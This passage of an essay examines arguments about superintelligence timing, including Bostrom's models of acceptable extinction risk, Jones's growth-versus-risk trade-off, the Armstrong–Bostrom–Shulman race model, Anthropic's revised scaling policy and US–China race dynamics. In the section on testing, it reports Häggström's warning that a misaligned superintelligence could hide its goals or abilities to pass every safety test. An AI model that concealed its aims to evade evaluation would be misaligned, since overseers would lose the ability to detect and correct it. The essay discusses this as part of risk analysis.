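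Gebru and Torres's best argument is about safety testing and doesn't depend on ancestry. Engineers make a bridge or a drug safe by testing it for a stated use under stated conditions. A system meant to do everything has no stated use, so nobody can test it this way, and Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build narrower systems with a defined purpose. Developers do test general models for particular dangers, but only ones they have thought of. Many people who fear superintelligence would gladly accept this argument, so it is odd to count them among Gebru and Torres's opponents.

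In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed Kurzweil's forecasts and made a milder version of the complaint about neglected problems. He accepted that people might build superintelligent AI within about a century, but denied that this removed the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change. His argument doesn't depend on the claim that futurists share an ideology. It was easier to make when the singularity seemed a hundred years away. If the singularity could begin within a few years, it deserves as much attention as those problems, though a company that expects it soon still has the same duty to pay its data workers properly.

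## How much risk is worth taking to get superintelligence sooner?

To weigh the deaths from delay, which Andreessen stressed, against the deaths that haste might cause, we must first decide whose lives to count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counted only people already alive and concluded that they should often accept a high risk of catastrophe to get superintelligence soon.

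### Everyone who might ever live

"Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's 2003 paper, opens with an argument for moving quickly. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to keep people alive, so every second before humanity settles space wastes some of it. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain 10^13 stars, and supposed that 10^10 people could live around each one, for a total of 10^23 people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second.

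But a delay loses only the time it lasts, whereas extinction loses all the time that would have followed. Suppose the stars stay usable for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years then wastes 1% of that time, about as much as we would lose in expectation if the risk of extinction rose by one percentage point. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut the risk by one percentage point.

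This reasoning assumes that if humanity survives the dangers ahead, it can expect to last for a very long time. If the risk of extinction instead stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last only 1,000 years, and one percentage point would be worth about 10 years of delay. That would still be a long pause for the AI industry, but the case for caution would no longer be overwhelming. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad, who also doubts the intelligence explosion, examined three arguments that the risk will become very low after a dangerous period and found none of them convincing.

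Both calculations take the *impersonal view*, which counts people who may exist later as well as people alive now. The *person-affecting view* judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this second view, extinction might be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each living person's life, making it a harm comparable to world poverty and disease. He added that advanced technology might let some of those people live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. They would then want the technology to arrive quickly, and would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom compares these two risks in his 2026 paper.

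### A fatal illness and a risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play stays safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

His simplest model has one choice, which is to launch superintelligence now or never. He takes the average person alive today to have 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and keep it there. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

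(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

At a risk of 97%, everyone dies in 97 out of 100 such gambles. In the other three, people live long enough to raise the average to 42 years, just above the 40 they could expect without the gamble. Few people would take it, and Bostrom doesn't propose it. The 97% figure comes from a model in which nobody can wait for developing superintelligence to become safer.

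### How long to wait

In the next model, safety research gradually reduces the risk that a launch kills everyone, so the question is when to launch. Let p be the current risk and s the rate at which research reduces it. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the yearly death rate after a successful launch.

Waiting one more year lowers the risk by s × p. It also gives everyone a year of ordinary life, which is a fraction m1 of the 1,400 years they hope for. But a share m0 of the population dies during the year, and each of those people loses a 1 − p chance of the long life. The best moment to launch is when the gain from waiting equals the loss:

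s × p + m1 = m0 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s)

With m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400, the numerator is 0.0243. Suppose the risk today is 50%. If s is 0.1, so that risk drops by about a tenth each year, the launch point is 0.0243/0.125, or 19%. Risk takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, to fall that far. If s is 0.5, the launch point is 4.6% and the wait is 4.8 years. If s is 0.01, the launch point is 69%, which is above today's risk, so there is no reason to wait.

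This matches the solution in the paper's first appendix, except that Bostrom states progress as the fraction by which risk drops in a year. If the risk halves every year, s is 0.69 and the wait is 3.9 years. The waits below, in years, are calculated with the same formula.

| Risk today | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
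| 80% | 14.2 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.9 | 6.0 |

The worthwhile wait is short when research reduces the risk quickly, and it can also be short when research is so slow that waiting achieves little. It is long when the risk starts very high and research reduces it slowly.

In the standard case, with 50% risk and s = 0.1, launching at once gives people a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.5 years raises it to about 900. By then 21% of the people alive today would have died, and the launch would still have a 19% chance of killing the rest.

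The 21% is much too high. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. The model's annual death rate is 2.5% because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 1%, the wait in the standard case rises from 9.5 years to about 18, and the risk at launch drops to 8%. Spreading deaths evenly makes hurrying look considerably better than it is for waits of ten or twenty years, though it matters less for very long waits because the death rate among people now living will climb as they age.

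### What else changes the answer

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. Putting the standard case through the formulas in his appendices gives these waits:

| What the model includes | Wait in years |
|---|---|
| Length of life only | 9.5 |
| Discounting of future years at 3% a year | 11.6 |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | 6.7 |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 8.5 |

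Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. This makes the 1,400 years worth less, since most of them are far in the future, but hardly changes how much the danger of dying soon counts. In the now-or-never choice, a 3% discount rate cuts the tolerable risk from 97% to 44%. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. But even a 3% rate can lengthen the wait considerably. For example, with 50% risk and s at 0.01, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years.

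A better life after launch has the opposite effect, up to a point. Even if life became infinitely better, the wait in the standard case would still be 3.4 years, because only people who survive the launch can enjoy it. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting. Impatient people then want to launch earlier, because waiting postpones the better life.

The last row accounts for caution about risk. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom therefore uses a curve from health economics on which a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as valuable. This caution is mild and lowers the now-or-never threshold only from 97% to 93%.

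All these figures are for an average person, but individuals' interests conflict. Someone with nine years left to live should want a launch at any risk below 52%, by the same formula with s at 0.1. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after success, so under the formula that person has no reason for now to accept any risk. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gives priority to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch.

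He considers the objection that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life, so the young should come first. He replies that extra years look unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people disagree that seventy years is enough. One study asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a year of life they would trade for spending the rest of it in excellent health, and over two thirds would part with a month or less.

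### Fast to AGI, then a pause

So far safety research has advanced at a constant rate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers build a system with AGI-level abilities and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

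A simple example shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of killing everyone when it is ready, and s is 1 for the first year and 0.1 after that. While s is 1, the launch point is 2.4%, so the developer should wait the whole year, which reduces the risk to 18%. Research then slows down, and the drop in s raises the launch point to 19%, so the developer should launch despite the remaining 18% risk.

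The same reasoning counts against a long wait for AGI. People die at the same rate during that wait as during a later pause, but each year of research achieves less. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his scenarios, he finds it best to shorten the period before AGI and use some of the time saved for a pause at the end.

The burst of safety progress is a plausible guess, but nobody has measured it. The advice also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom notes that the leading company is a few months ahead, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. A company that hurries to AGI and then can't pause has given up the safety work it could have done in the earlier years and gets little in return. He adds that systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, which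 would be a reason to keep any pause short.

Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing the date in advance. Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how risky the finished system is, and treats seven levels of risk from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%, as equally likely. Developers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its current risk. After the first cut, the average risk is 40%. By Bayes's rule, passing the test lowers this estimate to 24%, and failing raises it to 64%. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and delay if it keeps failing.

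Testing works only if dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or abilities, and so could pass every test. Bostrom mentions that tests are also of little use unless the people in charge will delay when a system fails.

### Who counts, and who decides?

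Giving future people even a little weight makes the wait much longer. In an online discussion of the 2026 paper, one reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the standard case, they would then wait 20 years rather than 9.5, and the risk at launch would be 7% instead of 19%. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths don't end humanity, so the main drawback of waiting is the chance that some other disaster does. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the same kind of calculation gives a wait of 39 years and a 1% risk at launch.

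Häggström thinks Bostrom chose the wrong view to publish first. He argues that because the paper leaves the impersonal analysis for later, Bostrom can disown the paper's reckless implications as merely the result of a calculation, while policymakers read it as advice.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion by saying that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a sounder view. He added that philosophers often work out what a position implies without holding it, and argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Most people would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile tomorrow, even if everyone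 alive lived out a happy life, yet the loss in these models would be zero.

That example seems decisive against using the person-affecting models alone, though Bostrom never said anyone should. He states that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But the abstract opens with the comparison to surgery before mentioning the moral view behind it, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the comparison for his overall conclusion.

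People alive now also care about more than how long they themselves live. Bostrom considers grandparents who would accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren. He replies that younger people who love their parents would accept an earlier one, so the two effects roughly cancel. This is reasonable if people care only about how long their relatives live. But many parents want their children to outlive them and have children of their own, and a catastrophe that killed three generations at once would defeat that wish in a way that a grandparent's death at 85 does not.

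Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and few would accept even 1%. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently after a cancer diagnosis. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject risking everyone's life for the chance of longer lives on those grounds.

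The models also assume that no outcome is worse than death. Several readers feared that a few people might use a superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The more likely such outcomes are, the less risk is worth taking. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive. His thresholds refer to the chance of extinction, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher.

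How long it is worth waiting for superintelligence also depends on whether other treatments could keep people alive longer in the meantime. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the wait in the standard case would grow from 9.5 years to 25. In a similar example from Bostrom, people who became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years might wait 50 years for a much safer launch, while facing a lower total risk of death than people now face in ten years.

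One critic pointed out that the paper models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that better longevity medicine would favour waiting, as would *cryonics*, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later doctors can revive them. But he thought medical progress had been slow so far, and noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also thought AI short of superintelligence might help medicine, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come late. The critic's point still stands, because whether the risk of superintelligence is worth taking depends partly on how likely medicine is to extend lives without it.

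The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A surgeon operates on one patient, who can refuse, whereas whoever launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he considers a little too strict, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all.

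A defender of speed could answer that people who die during a delay didn't consent to it either. That is true, and the delay is as final for them as a catastrophe would be. But a majority that chooses to wait can change its mind later, which it could not do after dying in a failed launch. Old and young people also have different interests, which makes it hard to see how a company could make this choice on everyone's behalf.

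### Would wealth justify the risk?

Bostrom's risk thresholds are high because he counts longer life as a benefit. Charles Jones, the economist behind the 1995 model of research, asked what risk people should accept if AI only made them richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal the next year, he supposed that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it is used. He also considered a 2% chance, and said he had made up both numbers to illustrate the trade-off.

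Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, a ratio of roughly six. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and takes away 1% of the value of life, so people should keep going until the ratio reaches ten (10% divided by 1%). It eventually will, because extra money matters less to people as they grow richer, while they still want to stay alive.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. One common assumption, log utility, is that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Suppose AI makes consumption grow 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People should then switch it off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life is worth six times consumption today, and under log utility it reaches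 ten times when people are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years. Their chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so they accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold falls to five times consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so they should switch the AI off immediately.

If the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer, they should be far more careful. With a standard measure of risk aversion set at 2 instead of 1, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. On that assumption, even infinite wealth would raise a person's well-being by only about a sixth, so people should accept at most a 14% risk in a single gamble for it.

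Jones found one important exception, which agrees with Bostrom's result. If AI also lengthens lives, people can rationally accept large risks, because they are risking years of life to gain more years of life. Altman's promise that everyone will soon be rich therefore justifies much less danger than Kurzweil's promise that nobody will have to grow old. Jones also shows that poor people should be more willing to take the risk than rich people, since extra money would help them more. This implies that the people who run AI companies, who are very rich, should be less willing than poorer people to take it.

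These results are also easy to get wrong. *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to cases in which a pause makes AI safer. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had sometimes made it return a good choice instead of the best one. In the corrected results, some pause is worthwhile in certain cases.

### Does faster growth shorten the dangerous period?

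Jones and Bostrom assume that moving faster reduces safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that speed could make humanity safer, even if future generations count. In his model, people first become advanced enough to destroy themselves, and only later rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. Existential risk therefore rises and then falls, and we may be living near the peak, in what he called a "time of perils". Faster growth increases the risk at first but gets people through this period sooner. But if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and research quickly yields less and less, catastrophe may be unavoidable at any speed.

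Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that acceleration usually lowers total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and become rich enough to pay for safety sooner. According to the abstract of a later version, reprinted on Marginal Revolution under the same title (2025), the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

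Whether this applies to superintelligence depends on where the danger comes from. *State risk* builds up for as long as people live with a dangerous technology, as they do with nuclear weapons. *Transition risk* comes from trying something new, such as launching a superintelligence for the first time. Moving faster reduces state risk by shortening the dangerous period. But according to a passage from the paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), doing risky experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged, or raises it if the danger grows more than proportionally with the pace.

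Suppose a dangerous period lasts 100 years with a 0.5% risk of extinction each year. Humanity's chance of surviving it is 61%. If people get through it in 50 years at the same yearly risk, the chance rises to 78%. But if going twice as fast also doubles the yearly risk, the chance is 61% again, and if it triples the yearly risk, the chance drops to 47%.

A race to superintelligence could easily resemble the last case, because a company that skips tests to beat a rival reaches each step sooner but makes it more dangerous. Faster progress on vaccines or nuclear safety doesn't have this drawback. Someone can therefore accept Aschenbrenner's argument about growth and still want superintelligence to arrive slowly.

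## How do these visions press companies and governments to hurry?

Belief in a coming singularity can push companies and governments to hurry. Believers may argue that superintelligence is near, that whoever has it first will gain a decisive advantage, and that somebody will build it whatever anyone else does. They conclude that it is better to build it themselves than to leave it to a rival, and that to be first they need money, staff and laws that don't slow them down.

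People who run AI companies say they hold the first of these beliefs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, as saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". But a company that needs investors benefits from such public statements, so private letters are better evidence of what its leaders believe.

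In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

### How singularity circles helped start the companies

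DeepMind, the company Altman was worried about, had roots in the singularity movement. In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at this conference and secured his backing for DeepMind. Alton's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. The founders started the company in November 2010, and Google bought it in 2014.

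Few investors took AGI seriously in 2010, so it mattered that one investor had already spent years among people who did. DeepMind might still have survived without him, by finding money elsewhere or joining Google sooner.

Fear played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly a warning, yet *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lists Altman, Musk and Thiel among those who endorsed it. Early in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of the AI race in July 2015 at Musk's birthday party, where the guests included Google's chief executive, Larry Page. Musk didn't share Page's relaxed attitude to machines one day replacing people, and he didn't want Page to control the technology. In 2021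 several OpenAI staff left, partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* (Ben's Bites) summarizes the same history and concludes that the people most afraid of AI decided they should build it.

In a tweet of 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot (2023) reprinted, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested Altman and many of his peers in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

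Altman was needling a critic, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe given the work of the engineers who designed the chips. His specific claims are more credible, because the one about DeepMind fits the other accounts and he was in a position to know why he started OpenAI. A warning could plausibly draw people into building superintelligence, since anyone who warns that it could end the world is also telling people that it is possible and immensely powerful. Readers who trust themselves more than Google may conclude that they should build it first.

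### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that reason this way and compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

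A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, and each extra win is worth s. The cost is that it would have won half the time anyway, and now has an extra ε chance of disaster in those cases, which costs ε/2. Cutting safety pays as long as s is above 1/2, so both teams stop at 1/2. The general rule is

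s = µ/(e × n)

with full safety whenever this comes to 1 or more.

The two teams therefore face a 50% chance of disaster. Each still wins half the time, because both have cut safety equally. Each team's expected payoff is now 0.25, whereas it would have been 0.5 if both had stayed fully safe.

The risk rises with more teams, reaching 80% with five. Each of the five would win only a fifth of the time anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. By this reasoning, the founding of OpenAI and then Anthropic would have raised the risk, unless the newcomers reduced enmity or persuaded the others to be more careful.

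Knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

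When a team knows only its own capability, it takes more risk the weaker it is. With two teams and e = 1, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The winner's capability averages 2/3 when µ = 1, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk averages 67%.

If everyone's capability is public, how careful the leader can be without losing the race depends on the size of its lead. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, with its safety set at 0.3. Its rival could draw level only by taking no precautions at all, which would make disaster certain, so the rival has no reason to try. If the leader were any safer, the rival could overtake it and still have some chance of success. When e is 1, the leader's safety therefore equals its lead, so disaster is most likely when the race is close.

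The second row of the table, where µ is 2, shows the effect of information most clearly. Capability matters so much there that teams take every precaution if they don't know where they stand. Once they know, weak teams and teams in close races take fewer precautions. This weakens the case for companies publishing more about their progress, but the model leaves out regulators and voters, who could use the same information to demand more safety.

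Adding teams does not always raise the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also assumes that all safety work slows a team down, but some of it makes a product easier to sell. Still, the model shows how belief in the singularity could do damage. If AI were an ordinary product, losing the race would mean losing some customers, and e might be 0.5 or less. Two uninformed teams with µ at 1 would then be completely safe. If the technology stays the same but both teams become convinced that the first superintelligence will settle who controls the future, e rises towards 1 and the risk rises to 50%.

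### Why a careful company keeps building

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for continuing to develop AI in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He described how AI could escape control, help terrorists, entrench dictators and destroy jobs, yet he thought stopping its development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. The basic method for building powerful AI is simple enough, he argued, that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, autocracies would continue. He wanted democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips, which would give careful developers some time to spend on safety.

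Häggström credits Amodei for writing openly about the risks but thinks the essay treats its critics poorly. Amodei complained that some of them use language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. Häggström asks how anyone could discuss a plan to build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's own phrase, without sounding like science fiction. He also objects that Amodei dismisses theoretical arguments for catastrophe by citing his years of experience with AI systems, without explaining what that experience taught him. Häggström says that if Amodei has learned something reassuring, he should share the details.

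That seems fair, but Häggström is on weaker ground when he guesses that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, since nobody outside can check. He also says little about Amodei's main premise, that others would build transformative AI anyway. Every company can say this about its rivals, and Anthropic is one of the rivals that OpenAI and Google would point to if asked to stop. Others may well build it if one company stops, but not if all of them do, so the premise is a better argument against stopping alone than against an agreement to stop. In September 2026 Amodei himself called for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace.

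Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whether or not its competitors paused too. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

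Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this almost exactly, because when capabilities are public, a company without a lead must give up all safety precautions to compete. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore coherent, and an unconditional pledge might only have made the company fall behind its competitors. But a promise to be careful only when ahead offers little protection in a close race, when the danger is greatest.

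The change is also good evidence that competition can weaken a written safety commitment, because the company gave competition as its reason. It is weaker evidence that belief in superintelligence was responsible, since a company that cared only about revenue would have been at least as keen to drop an expensive promise.

### Nations in a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose work on growth and existential risk was cautiously optimistic, applied the argument to nations in "Situational Awareness" (June 2024). He had worked at OpenAI until that spring. He extrapolated from the gains between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and thought it strikingly plausible that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He argued that automated research could then fit a decade of progress into a year or less, and that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. He therefore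 wanted the United States to protect its laboratories from Chinese spies and build its data centres at home, and he expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028.

He argued for a lead partly on safety grounds, saying that a lead of a year or two, rather than two months, would let America slow down at the most dangerous moment. The race model partly supports him, because the leader's safety rises with its lead. But in the model a lead comes from luck. A country that tries to gain one by going faster gives its rival a reason to go faster too, and both may end up in the same relative position with fewer precautions.

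Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund based on his forecasts, which managed more than $1.5 billion within about a year. In November 2024, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its top recommendation.

Some people who accept the premise do not want a race, including Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who published "Superintelligence Strategy" in 2025. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* sets out their reasoning. AI that automates AI research could give the first nation to have it a growing lead in both attack and defence. Its rivals might therefore threaten sabotage rather than let it finish. A country that hurried towards superintelligence could then provoke an attack before it gained any of the benefits.

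RAND, an American research institute, has compared the choice Washington and Beijing face to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government values going slowly together at 6 and racing together at 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Whatever the other does, each government does better by racing, so both race and get 5, even though going slowly together would have given each 6.

A large enough shared danger changes each country's incentives. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extended a model of the race to include risks such as misalignment and misuse, and concluded that these could create conditions for cooperation. In the example above, suppose that a catastrophe would leave both countries with nothing, and that its chance is 50% if one country races and 60% if both do. Racing alone is now worth 5, less than the 6 from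 going slowly together. But against a rival who races, going slowly is worth 1 and racing is worth 2. Each government would therefore want to go slowly only if it trusted the other to do the same, so convincing both of the danger helps but isn't enough.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however fast others go. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), RAND's podcast about the paper, Mueller blames several dangers on the belief that an intelligence explosion will inevitably let one state dominate the world. Frelinger adds that states acting on expectations about the future are hard to predict and easy to misunderstand.

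American policy has mostly favoured speed. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", told agencies to remove rules that hold AI back, to issue permits for data centres faster and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money. It also recommended research on how AI systems work and tests for national security risks. The plan justified speed by the economic and military benefits of leading in AI, and very little of it depends on a belief in superintelligence.

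In September 2026 RAND published a much more hesitant strategy, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises. It describes seven possible approaches:

- for living alongside advanced AI: American dominance, joint development with China, or preparing society for the effects;
- for preventing it: a worldwide moratorium, deterrence that extends to destroying foreign programmes, or fortified settlements if all else fails;
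- acceleration, which trusts markets and rapid trial and error to produce safety along the way.

The best strategy depends on questions nobody can yet answer, such as how close the danger is, whether countries can restrain themselves and whether a single country could gain a decisive lead. In RAND's 2026 video *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Matt Chessen argues that committing too early or too late would close off options. RAND wants the government to spend money now on what it would need to make that choice later.

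Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has an interest in which rules the government adopts. Donors who also fund work on AI risk, including Longview and Coefficient Giving, helped pay for the RAND research, though RAND says they have no influence over its findings. RAND's researchers take superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner does but reach a different conclusion. Believing that superintelligence may come soon leads to a race only if people also believe that the winner takes everything and that nobody can hold back.

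Companies also try to influence policy through elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who want strict state laws on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on the most powerful models. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Andreessen's firm has reason to oppose strict laws because of both the vision and its investments, so its donations can't show which matters more.

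### Would companies hurry anyway?

One can accept all this and still doubt that the vision makes much difference. In *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, an online discussion about whether warnings speed AI up, one reader asked for evidence beyond the founding of a few companies. Another answered that market forces would eventually produce AGI whether or not anyone warned about it.

Fisher and Severini argue that confidence in AGI's arrival rests on three assumptions that science can't settle: that machine intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, that long-run history is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. People who accept these assumptions feel great pressure to be first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

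Expert surveys may have helped give the belief authority. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside the forecasts of Vinge and Kurzweil and used surveys of experts, which look more scientific. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the people behind the surveys had run, and people who take AGI seriously are more likely to answer questions about it. Readers may therefore have mistaken some of the singularity movement's own expectations for independent expert opinion.

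This history of ideas makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't measure its effect. Fisher and Severini don't compare companies whose leaders believe in AGI with companies whose leaders don't, or estimate how much slower progress would have been without the belief. Belief also can't make a method work, so if making models larger had stopped improving them in 2021, rivalry would not have produced the systems of 2026.

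Ordinary commerce explains some of the haste, even without these visions. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison reprints from evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Altman proposed releasing a model that people could run on their own computers before Stability, a rival start-up, "or someone else" did. He expected the release to discourage similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Altman had also written the 2015 email about beating Google, so commerce and these visions can motivate the same person.

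There is now enough money in AI to attract people with no interest in the singularity. Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August, and anonymous sources later put it near $70 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported.

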